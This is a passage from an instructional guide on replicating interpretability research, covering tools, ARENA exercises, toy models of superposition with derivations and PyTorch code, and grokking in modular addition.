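For induction heads, Nanda released attention-only toy models, which have no MLP layers, for the older loading path, HookedTransformer. HookedTransformer and TransformerBridge support different lists of models, so a team should check that its chosen model loads before settling on a version. For students who want to train a model themselves, TransformerLens can build a small untrained transformer from a list of settings and a seed with `boot_native`.

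TinyStories is a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. Models with a few million parameters can learn to write similar stories, so a student can study real, though simple, English without a large model. For *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 five-layer models on these stories and released them with checkpoints at every 10% of training. In 28 of the models, each MLP layer keeps only its $K$ largest neuron activations and sets the rest to zero. In their main model, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer can be active at a time.

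Students can check a sparse autoencoder trained on these models against something close to a known answer, because an MLP layer's output in the main model is a sum of at most eight known vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on such outputs and paired each known vector with the most similar one the autoencoder learned. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.465. A transcoder, a related network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Students could repeat this comparison in a different layer.

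The known vectors are only neurons, and a neuron need not correspond to one human concept. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to guess which new examples would activate it. Its guesses were right 87% of the time for the main model and 61% for an ordinary model with a similar loss, compared with 50% for random guessing. All 35 models share one seed, so a team can't use them to test whether a result depends on the seed.

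The choice of tools and models for each project is then fairly simple:

| Project | Software | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Toy models of superposition | PyTorch alone | Tiny network that the student trains |
| Grokking in modular addition | PyTorch, with TransformerLens for hooks | One-layer transformer that the student trains |
| Induction heads | TransformerLens | Two-layer attention-only model, or Pythia to follow training |
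| Indirect object identification | TransformerLens | GPT-2 small |
| Sparse autoencoders | SAELens, with Neuronpedia for comparison | GPT-2 small, a small Pythia model or a TinyStories model |

nnsight could replace TransformerLens in any of these projects. It is the better choice for teams that plan to extend their result to a very large model.

### The ARENA exercises

ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is an in-person course in London that trains people for technical work on AI safety. It publishes its exercises online with explanations, automatic tests and full solutions. Its interpretability chapter covers all five results. The introductory set teaches TransformerLens through induction heads. Another set replicates the work on indirect object identification using direct logit attribution, activation patching and path patching (a variant that patches a single connection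 between components). Other sets cover modular addition, superposition and sparse autoencoders. *Unit 2* of an online BlueDot course lists only the sets on building transformers and on induction heads as main resources, and the material on the other four results is optional.

In early 2026, ARENA reorganised its material, moved it to a new website and split the long set on sparse autoencoders into two. Set 1.3.3 covers individual autoencoders and is the one to use for the replication. Set 1.4.2 covers circuits made of autoencoder latents, and in it students build attribution graphs from scratch before they use circuit-tracer. The interpretability chapter also gained sets on linear probes and on activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A new chapter covers alignment science. Syllabuses from before March 2026 may use the old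 set numbers.

ARENA estimates that each new exercise set takes one to two days. If the older sets take about as long, a beginner working on indirect object identification needs three to six days, or 24 to 48 hours at eight hours a day, to complete the sets on transformers from scratch, the introduction to interpretability and the task itself. The budget in the previous section gives each student only 15 hours for reading and exercises, so beginners would have to skip many exercises or take a course on transformers beforehand.

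The best evidence on how long the whole chapter takes is ARENA's survey of the 26 people who completed ARENA 8.0 in June 2026. They spent one week on interpretability and estimated on average that reaching the same level alone would have taken 2.4 weeks. Participants in the two previous rounds estimated 3.2 and 3.5 weeks. At 40 hours a week, 2.4 weeks is 96 hours. A student with 6 hours a week would need 16 weeks, which is longer than most terms.

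The fall from 3.5 to 2.4 weeks doesn't show that the material has become easier. The June group had more participants with or working towards a doctorate than the January group. Some June participants also reported reaching only about half of the intended material, which would leave them less to relearn alone. Better coding assistants may also have contributed, but the survey can't separate these explanations.

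Participants also rated their confidence in identifying circuits, which rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10. In the January round, ARENA recorded a rise from 4.2 to 8.7. These are self-ratings, not test results, and there was no comparison group. ARENA had used a coding test and interviews to select the June participants from about 570 applicants. They worked full-time and in pairs, with teaching assistants in the room. A student who does the same exercises alongside other courses will probably get through less.

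### What remains difficult

With these tools, a student who knows Python can load GPT-2 small and run a first ablation in an afternoon. A sweep over all 144 heads needs only a loop around the same code. This is why a team can hope to replicate a language model result in 72 hours of work.

The tools don't give an error message when an experiment runs but measures the wrong thing. For example, TransformerLens adds a beginning-of-text marker to prompts by default, which moves every word one position to the right. In the prompt about the store, "Mary" is then at position 2, and a student who patches position 1 changes "When" instead. The tokenizer also treats "Mary" and " Mary" as different tokens, so a student who leaves out the space gets the wrong token's logit.

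Even with a library, a team must choose the corrupted prompts, decide which sentences to average over in a mean ablation, and work out whether an effect is small because a head is unimportant or because another head compensates. In an exercise notebook, the author has already made these choices and removed the mistakes. A team that has only completed exercises will probably first face these choices when it writes its own prompts for the extension, and should leave time for them.

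## Toy models of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 15 parameters to fit five features into two dimensions. A student can write the whole experiment in plain PyTorch.

### The model and its loss

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each of which is one feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The probability that it is active, $1-S$, is the density. The network squeezes the input into $m$ dimensions, fewer than $n$, and then rebuilds it:

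$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the hidden space. Because the same matrix compresses and rebuilds the input, the output for feature $i$ is

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum is the interference from the other features, which disappears if their directions are all orthogonal to $W_i$. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance:

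$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance $I_i$ determines how heavily the loss weights an error in feature $i$. It is separate from density, since a rare feature can matter a great deal when it occurs.

### Why sparse features can share a dimension

With two equally important features and one hidden dimension, $W$ is two numbers. If $W = [1, 0]$, the network keeps the first feature and ignores the second, so it can only output the second feature's average. The expected loss is then $p/3 - p^2/4$, where $p$ is the density.

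With $W = [1, -1]$, the features point in opposite directions and the outputs (with zero bias) are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exact, because the ReLU sets the negative one to zero. If both are active, for example with values 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, and each is wrong by 0.3. Errors occur only when both features are active, so the expected loss is $p^2/3$.

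| Density $p$ | Loss if the second feature is ignored | Loss if the features share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing is better below a density of 4/7, or about 0.57. Without the ReLU it would never be better. The active feature would then push the other output below zero, and even with the best biases the loss would be twice that of ignoring one feature. For linear networks in general, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result by Saxe and colleagues, which gives a loss of roughly

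$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

A linear network lowers the left-hand sum by representing more features, but once it has used all its dimensions, the added interference on the right raises the loss by at least as much. With a ReLU, negative interference adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active.

The bias reduces small positive interference. In a regular pentagon with arrows of length 1, an active feature adds 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two. The ReLU removes the −0.81, and a negative bias can remove much of the 0.31. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated that, for inputs with exactly one active feature, the best arrow length is 1.170 and the best bias is −0.282. With these values, the neighbours' outputs stay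 at zero until the active feature exceeds 0.67, and reach only 0.14 when the active feature is 1.

### Five features in two dimensions

The following code trains 20 networks at each of four densities, all at the same time:

```python
import torch

n, m, runs = 5, 2, 20
density = torch.tensor([1.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05]).repeat_interleave(runs)  # 1 - S
importance = 0.9 ** torch.arange(n)
W = torch.nn.Parameter(0.5 * torch.randn(len(density), m, n))
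b = torch.nn.Parameter(torch.zeros(len(density), n))
opt = torch.optim.Adam([W, b], lr=1e-3)

for step in range(10_000):
    x = torch.rand(1024, len(density), n)
    x = x * (torch.rand_like(x) < density[:, None])
    h = torch.einsum("kmn,bkn->bkm", W, x)
    out = torch.relu(torch.einsum("kmn,bkm->bkn", W, h) + b)
    loss = (importance * (x - out) ** 2).sum(-1).mean(0)   # one per network
    opt.zero_grad()
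    loss.sum().backward()
    opt.step()
```

For each density, the student then computes each network's loss on a large fresh batch, picks the network with the lowest loss, and draws the five columns of its weight matrix as arrows from the origin.

At density 1, the two most important features should have orthogonal columns, while the other three columns shrink to about zero. At 0.2 (80% sparsity), Elhage and colleagues found two opposite pairs at right angles, with only the least important feature missing. At 0.1, all five features form a pentagon. The densities at which the shape changes depend on the importances, so the order of the shapes is a better first check than the exact thresholds.

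To check a reimplementation numerically, the student can set all importances to 1 and generate inputs with exactly one active feature, chosen at random. For these inputs, Chen and colleagues' formula gives an expected loss of 0.0158 per input for the pentagon and 0.0567 for two opposite pairs with the fifth feature missing. A reimplementation that finds a pentagon should match the 0.0158 loss and the arrow length and bias above to two or three digits. Ordinary data at density 0.1 will give slightly different values, because about 8% of the inputs have two or more active features.

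The arrows are hard to draw in more than three dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues plot the matrix $W^T W$ for their model with 20 features, five dimensions and importances of $0.7^i$. On dense data, the matrix looks like an identity matrix for the five most important features and is zero elsewhere. As the data become sparser, entries appear off the diagonal, first among the less important features.

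### Feature dimensionality

To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues compare the squared length of its column with how strongly all the columns together project onto its direction. If $u_i = W_i / \|W_i\|$ is that direction, the feature's dimensionality is

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} (W_k \cdot u_i)^2}$$

The sum runs over all $n$ features, including feature $i$ itself.

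For an opposite pair with arrows of length 1, the feature and its partner each contribute 1 to the denominator, so $D_i = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$. In a regular pentagon the other four arrows lie at 72° and 144° on either side. If the arrows have length $l$, then

$$D_i = \frac{l^2}{l^2\,(1 + 2\cos^2 72° + 2\cos^2 144°)} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.19 + 1.31} = \frac{2}{5}$$

The length cancels, so the longer arrows in a trained pentagon don't affect the result. The five values add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Fred Zhang explains why in a comment published with the paper. When the directions are evenly spread, $D_i$ equals the leverage score, a quantity from linear algebra whose values always sum to the rank of the matrix. A column of exactly zero gives 0/0, which the student's code should treat as a dimensionality of 0.

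### The larger experiment and the phase diagram

The larger experiment uses 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The squared length of a column of $W$ is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared lengths, $\|W\|_F^2$, is roughly the number of represented features. Elhage and colleagues plot $30 / \|W\|_F^2$, the number of dimensions per represented feature, against sparsity. The curve falls as the data become sparser, but it has plateaus at 1 and 1/2. On the plateau at 1/2, which covers a wide range of sparsities, the network stores about 60 features in opposite pairs.

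Plotting each feature's dimensionality separately shows clusters at 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms, which are cubes with one face twisted), and at 0 for features that the network does not represent. Five features in three dimensions split into a triangle and a pair in orthogonal subspaces, so three features have dimensionality 2/3 and two have 1/2, rather than 3/5 each. Henighan and Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later noted that the clusters are often cleaner when more features have to fit in the same space and when training lasts longer.

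The phase diagram again uses two features and one dimension. The first feature has importance 1, the second has an importance $I$ between 0.1 and 10, and the density varies from 1 to 0.01. At each point the student records whether the network ignores the second feature, gives it the whole dimension or stores both in superposition. For $I$ up to 1, comparing the fixed weights $[1, 0]$ and $[1, -1]$ as before puts the boundary between ignoring the second feature and sharing the dimension at a density of $4I/(2 + 5I)$. This is 0.57 when the features are equally important and 0.16 when $I = 0.1$. Trained networks will deviate somewhat from this boundary because they also adjust their biases and the lengths of their weight vectors.

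The paper calls this a phase change because the best configuration switches abruptly. Elhage and colleagues also found an abrupt switch in the five-feature model when they made one feature progressively rarer, at a density of 0.05 with equal importances. The pentagon stretched smoothly until that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, and then the best solution became two pairs with the rare feature at zero. The loss curves of the two shapes cross at that point.

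Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features and one dimension exactly, without biases. He found another solution, in which both weights are about $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the network cannot distinguish the features. It occurs on dense data when both features are important, so seeing it in that corner of the diagram doesn't necessarily mean that a student's code is broken.

### Cost and usual failures

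A network with five features trains in seconds to minutes on a laptop, and *Toy Model of Superposition*, an online demo, trains one with 20 features in the browser. A 20 × 20 phase diagram with ten networks per point requires 4,000 networks, but each has only four parameters, and the code above can train many at once. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each replicated parts of the paper from an early draft, without the original code, and the OpenAI pair reported "very little fuss".

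Most failures come from local minima, which are solutions that training can't leave by small improvements. Two-dimensional hidden spaces are especially prone to them. Elhage and colleagues found even three dimensions much easier, and they kept the best of several runs for each plot. In the arrow plot, a local minimum typically looks like two clean opposite pairs where there should be a pentagon. A histogram of the final losses shows the problem clearly because the runs cluster around a few separate values (0.0158 and 0.0567 in the check above). If training ended too early, running it longer will move some of the networks to the lower value.

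Too few runs per setting cause the same problem less obviously. If 30% of runs reach the best solution, a single run misses it 70% of the time, but ten runs all miss it only about 3% of the time. In the phase diagram, too few runs produce isolated points of the wrong colour inside otherwise uniform regions. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks per point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

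Students also often confuse sparsity with density. The paper describes the phase diagram as varying sparsity "from 1.0 to 0.01", which has to mean density, since at a sparsity of 1 every input would be zero. Some tutorials use $S$ for the probability that a feature is active. If a student passes 0.9 as the density instead of the sparsity, the pentagon fails to appear and the plot shows only the most important features. If they pass 0 as the density, the inputs are all zero, the loss quickly becomes zero and the arrows stay at their random initial positions.

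The importance schedule can be too flat or too steep. With equal importances, the dense plot shows arrows in arbitrary directions, because nothing favours one pair of features over another. With too steep a schedule, the pentagon may not appear at any density. For $I_i = 0.5^i$ and one active feature per input, two opposite pairs have a loss of 0.0035, compared with 0.0061 for a regular pentagon. For a model with 80 features and 20 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues changed the schedule from $0.7^i$ to $0.9^i$. Keeping $0.7^i$ would have given the twentieth feature an importance of about 0.001 and left most of the plot empty.

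### Extensions

The easiest extension is to replace the output ReLU with another activation function. Redwood's Kshitij Sachan found that this changes the phase diagram considerably. Three larger follow-ups could each take a team several weeks.

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same model on a fixed set of $T$ examples instead of generating new data at every step. They used 10,000 features, a sparsity of 0.999 and two hidden dimensions, and scaled every input to length 1. With few examples, the network memorises them. The columns of $W$ show no clear pattern, but the hidden vectors $h$ of the training examples form a regular polygon with $T$ corners. With many examples, five of the features form a pentagon and the network represents almost none of the others. At intermediate values of $T$, the loss on new data rises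 before it falls as $T$ grows, which is called double descent.

Adam Jermyn's replication found the same three regimes at different points. Pentagons appeared at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the test loss peaked at about 5,000 instead of 1.01. Neither he nor the original team could explain the differences. A student should therefore aim to reproduce the order of the regimes and the bump in the test loss, and leave the exact position of the transition out of the pass criterion. Jermyn also varied the sparsity and found that networks start to learn real features once each feature has appeared about ten times in the data, which is an easy claim to test further.

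This experiment takes far more computation than the basic one. At 5,000 examples, each reconstruction has 50 million entries, and training takes 50,000 updates on the full dataset. In *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, Hobbhahn still found double descent with a tenth as many features and less sparse data. A team without a GPU should therefore start from his version, which has public notebooks.

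Chen and colleagues studied what happens during training. With six features and two dimensions, the loss stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly, and each flat stretch corresponds to a particular arrangement of the arrows. A hexagon has a loss of 0.0482, compared with 0.0618 for the best pentagon, but gradient descent never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon in their runs. They did see this transition between 600 and 700 examples in Bayesian inference, which weights all possible networks by how well they fit the data. A student could reproduce the plateaus with 1,000 examples, batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005, starting near an arrangement of two opposite pairs. The rest of the paper relies on singular learning theory, which is too much mathematics for most term projects.

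In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) use the model to explain why the loss of language models falls so regularly as the models grow. Their features are equally important but differ in frequency, and feature $i$ is active with probability proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. They control the amount of superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights a little at each step. In their version, a negative value pulls each feature's vector towards length 1, which forces the network to represent nearly every feature.

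With strong superposition, the loss is proportional to $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency distributions, where $m$ is the network's width, because the squared overlap between many vectors packed into $m$ dimensions shrinks as $1/m$. Doubling the width halves the loss. With almost no superposition and $\alpha > 1$, the loss comes from the features that the network ignores and falls roughly as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. For $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. A student can test both predictions with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100 by plotting loss against width on logarithmic axes and measuring the slope. Training takes 20,000 to 80,000 steps, and the code is public.

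Liu and colleagues also report that four families of open language models show strong superposition and a slope close to −1. This is the most direct link between the toy model and real systems among these follow-ups, but the matching slope doesn't prove that the cause is the same. Their toy model has no transformer layers and rebuilds its input instead of predicting the next token.

### Features put in by hand

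The obvious objection to these toy models is that the experimenters choose the features, making them sparse, independent and more numerous than the dimensions, and then find that the network uses exactly these properties. Elhage and colleagues accept much of this. They write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" and suspect that the geometry is partly specific to their model.

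The least realistic assumption is probably that features occur independently. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) replaces the artificial inputs with lists of which words occur in pieces of internet text. Words that tend to occur together can get directions that reinforce each other, so interference helps the reconstruction instead of damaging it. This arrangement is more common with weight decay. It produces clusters of related words and circular patterns, which researchers have seen in language models but the standard account doesn't explain. The original paper had already found that correlated features lie side by side when they can't all be orthogonal, but it treated interference mainly as harmful.

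The observations that first made superposition attractive are also open to doubt. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that some neurons may respond to unrelated things for incidental reasons, or only appear to because of the texts researchers used to examine them. It also notes that unrealistic assumptions limit where the theory applies but don't refute what follows from them. Some basic questions about the model itself are still open. For example, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) examines when a network with equally important features represents all of them and when it sacrifices some.

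Reproducing the pentagon shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but not how common it is in GPT-2. The toy model is still useful for testing other methods because its features are hand-made, so the correct answer is known. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to check whether a method for splitting a network into simple parts recovers the columns of $W$. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) validates a measure of superposition on 100 toy models before applying it elsewhere. Researchers also test sparse autoencoders on the toy model.

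The basic result is too small for a term project. Two students with some PyTorch experience can produce the five-feature plots in a day or two, and the larger experiment and the phase diagram might take another two weeks. Complete solutions are also easy to find. ARENA has exercises on most of the paper, and a public code companion from 2024 is meant to replicate every plot. An instructor should therefore treat the basic result as the first two or three weeks' work, ask students to derive the 4/7 threshold and the 2/5 by hand, and base most of the grade on the work that follows.

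The scaling experiment is the best choice for the remaining weeks, because it has a clear numerical target, a slope of −1, and each run takes little compute. Liu and colleagues switch each feature on independently, so a team that reproduces their slope could then make pairs of features always occur together and check whether the slope stays the same.

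## Grokking in modular addition

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported grokking, or delayed generalisation, in small transformers that learned tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Every number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table and fitted it almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly rose above chance for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level.

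Nanda and colleagues chose addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after division by 113 (so 100 + 50 gives 37).

### The network and its cost

The input has three tokens, "a b =", and the network gives its answer at the "=". The network is a one-layer transformer of width 128 with four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons and no layer normalisation. The training set is a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. Each step uses the whole training set, so one step is one epoch, and training lasts 40,000 epochs.

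The optimiser is AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. At every step, AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − 0.001 × 1 = 0.999, in addition to applying the gradient update. A weight that no longer receives gradient updates therefore shrinks to 37% of its size in 1,000 epochs.

The embeddings of 113 numbers and the "=" sign take 14,592 weights, the positions 384, attention 65,536, the MLP layer 131,712 and the unembedding 14,464. This makes about 227,000. Training costs roughly six operations per weight and token, so the whole run takes at most

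$$6 \times 227{,}000 \times (3{,}831 \times 3) \times 40{,}000 \approx 6 \times 10^{14}$$

operations. A laptop that sustains $10^{11}$ operations a second would finish in under two hours, and a GPU in minutes. Computing the test loss at every epoch would add more than three quarters to this cost, but every 100 epochs is often enough.

### The Fourier algorithm

The network turns addition into rotation. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/P$, where $P$ is the modulus. The algorithm has four steps:

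1. The embedding places each number on a circle, with $a$ at the point $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$ and $b$ at $(\cos w_k b, \sin w_k b)$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, $w_k(a+b)$. If the points are $(x_a, y_a)$ and $(x_b, y_b)$, the cosine is $x_a x_b - y_a y_b$ and the sine is $y_a x_b + x_a y_b$.
3. The output weights compare this angle with that of every possible answer $c$, which gives $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$. This is largest, at 1, when $c$ is the right answer.
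4. The logit of $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over a handful of frequencies.

(The paper misprints the formula for the cosine where it first describes the algorithm, with $a$ in both factors of the first product.)

Take $P = 7$ and the sum 3 + 5, which gives 1. At frequency 1, each unit is a turn of 51.4°, so 3 lies at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, or one full turn and 51.4°, which is where 1 lies. The logits are:

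| Answer $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 above the nearest wrong one. Adding frequency 2 widens the gap to 1.60, because wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other.

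At $P = 113$, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong ones. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is nearly a full turn. Every other frequency has some wrong answer just as close. Frequency 35 gives the answer that is wrong by 8 a score of −0.990, so adding the two scores rules that answer out. The network in the paper uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the closest wrong one, which is off by 16, would score 2.59.

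### Numbers to reach

The student starts with the neuron-logit map $W_L = W_U W_{out}$, which turns the 512 neuron activations into 113 logits. The published map consists almost entirely of ten waves in the answer $c$, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. Each wave has a direction in neuron space, and projecting the neuron activations onto it should give approximately a multiple of $\cos w_k(a+b)$ or $\sin w_k(a+b)$.

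To check the logits, the student fits all 113³ of them by least squares with one coefficient for each $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$. For the neurons, the student fits each activation with a polynomial of degree two in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with other seeds but repeated only some of the measurements on them:

| Measurement | Main run | Four other seeds |
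|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 3 or 4, different each time |
| Test loss | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Part of $W_L$ outside the key waves, by norm | under 0.55% | – |
| Variance of each projection explained by one wave in $a+b$ | 93–98% | 93–99% |
| Variance of the logits explained by the key cosines | 95% | – |
| Neurons with over 85% of variance explained by one frequency | 433 of 512 | – |
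| Loss with only the key frequencies left in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ (70% lower) | 5.5 to 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ (70–74% lower) |
| Loss with the key frequencies removed | 5.27 (removed at the neurons) | 6.5 to 11 (removed from the logits) |

The last two rows give the causal evidence. Uniform guessing has a loss of ln 113 ≈ 4.73, so the network does worse than guessing when its key frequencies are removed. Removing everything else lowers the loss, which means the rest of the logits was noise.

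### Restricted and excluded loss

Repeating the same two ablations on checkpoints saved during training shows how far the algorithm has developed before the test loss changes. Nanda and colleagues call the resulting losses progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the key frequencies and the constant term. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the logits keep everything except the key frequencies.

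```python
import torch

P = 113

def key_frequencies(W_L):              # W_L: (113 answers, 512 neurons)
    norms = torch.fft.rfft(W_L, dim=0).norm(dim=1)[1:]   # k = 1 to 56
    return [k + 1 for k, n in enumerate(norms) if n > 5 * norms.median()]

def split_logits(logits, freqs):       # logits: (a, b, c), in float64
    mask = torch.zeros(P, P, 1)
    for k in freqs:
        mask[k, k] = mask[-k, -k] = 1  # cosine and sine of w_k (a + b)
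    spectrum = torch.fft.fft2(logits, dim=(0, 1))
    key = torch.fft.ifft2(spectrum * mask, dim=(0, 1)).real
    restricted = key + logits.mean(dim=(0, 1))
    excluded = logits - key
    return restricted, excluded
```

The paper's definition can be read in two ways. It mentions 20 terms for five frequencies, which is four products of sines and cosines per frequency, but describes them as the waves in $a+b$, and each frequency has only two of those. The code keeps those two. To keep all four products, the student also sets `mask[k, -k]` and `mask[-k, k]` to 1. A replication should state which version it used.

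In the main run, the measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls with the training loss | High | – |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall | Falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling | Falls sharply |

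During circuit formation, the training loss stays flat while the excluded loss rises. The network is thus replacing memorised answers with the Fourier algorithm, although neither of the usual loss curves shows it. The test loss drops only when weight decay removes the memorised part, whose effect on unseen pairs had drowned out the algorithm. Grokking looks sudden, but most of the work happens beforehand. (Induction heads, the subject of the next section, also appear abruptly in training.)

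Nanda and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the switch from memorising to the Fourier algorithm. Memorising requires larger weights as the number of training pairs grows, while the Fourier algorithm does not. With enough pairs, the Fourier algorithm reaches the same training loss with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it.

The measures can't predict when a network will grok, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. One alternative is to compute an excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) proposes another, the Fourier fraction. The student averages each hidden feature over all pairs with the same sum, then divides the variance of these averages, pooled across features, by the pooled total variance. The result is 1 if the features depend only on $a+b$, and computing it doesn't require choosing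 frequencies.

### What another seed changes

All five published networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400 and went through the three phases in the same order. The later phases ended at different times, so a replication need not match epochs 9,400 and 14,000. It need not match the key frequencies either. The four extra seeds gave {2, 9, 19, 31}, {40, 44, 53}, {31, 45, 49, 52} and {17, 32, 42, 51}, which share only two frequencies with the main run. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of frequencies to a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies a head start.

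A student should expect about three to five key frequencies, a final test loss near 2 × 10⁻⁷, projections with more than 90% of their variance explained, and a loss that falls by about 70% when only the key frequencies remain. The figure of 433 neurons is harder to judge because the paper doesn't report how it varies across seeds. About 85% of the neurons would be a reasonable expectation, and a student who runs five seeds could measure that variation.

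The pattern of frequencies is also sparse in networks without attention, though less so than in transformers. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which uses $P = 97$, five frequencies hold 98.5% of the energy in a transformer's embedding, but about 75% in networks without attention. These figures come from one seed per architecture.

### Usual failures

The most common failure is that the network never generalises because it has too little weight decay or none. PyTorch's AdamW defaults to 0.01, but the right value is 1. Without weight decay, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking, and the excluded loss didn't rise either, so the circuit had not begun to form. Dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) with a probability of 0.2 or 0.5 worked as a substitute, but an L1 penalty didn't.

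The million-step run by Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay, so weight decay isn't strictly necessary if training runs long enough. They also found that it more than halved the amount of data needed, compared with most other interventions. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) traces grokking to the size of the weights, and reports eliminating it on algorithmic data and inducing it on images and text. Stronger decay makes networks grok sooner. Nanda and colleagues say this too, but the epoch counts they give for decays of 0.3 and 3 contradict it, so students are better off not using them.

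Too much training data removes the delay. With 60% or more of the pairs in the training set, the test loss falls together with the training loss, so there is no grokking to study. With 10% or 20%, the network didn't generalise within 40,000 epochs. The delay appears between 30% and 50%. A student who splits the data 80/20 out of habit will get a network that adds perfectly, and may not realise that the delay is missing.

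A run stopped too early looks like ordinary overfitting. At epoch 5,000, training accuracy is 100% but test accuracy is low, and most machine learning courses would advise stopping there. Stopping as soon as test accuracy reaches 100% can also be too early, because the memorised part of the solution may still be present, making the frequencies look less sparse than in the paper.

The code above reads the frequencies from the student's own $W_L$ because networks can use different ones. Some students will instead look for frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in a network that doesn't use them. The restricted loss will then stay high, and the network will seem to have found a different algorithm. Nanda and colleagues keep frequencies with "nontrivial coefficients" but give no threshold. The code uses five times the median, the threshold that Nguyen (2026) applies to the embedding in *The Discrete-Log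 Clock*, a study of multiplication. If a network has perfect accuracy but the chosen frequencies fit its logits poorly, the threshold may have missed a frequency. In one of the published networks, trained on 80% of the data, the two listed frequencies explain only 64% of the variance.

The last problem is numerical precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number above 1 is about 1 + 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so losses around 2 × 10⁻⁷ are mostly rounding error. Many gradients also round to zero, and Nanda and colleagues could cause sudden spikes in the loss by computing it at lower precision. Converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before computing the loss avoids these problems.

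### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

That the network uses circles and a few frequencies is well established. Researchers disagree about step 2, in which it combines the two points.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the algorithm above the clock, because it adds angles as the hands of a clock do. This requires multiplying a function of $a$ by a function of $b$. Their alternative, the pizza, only averages the two points:

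$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

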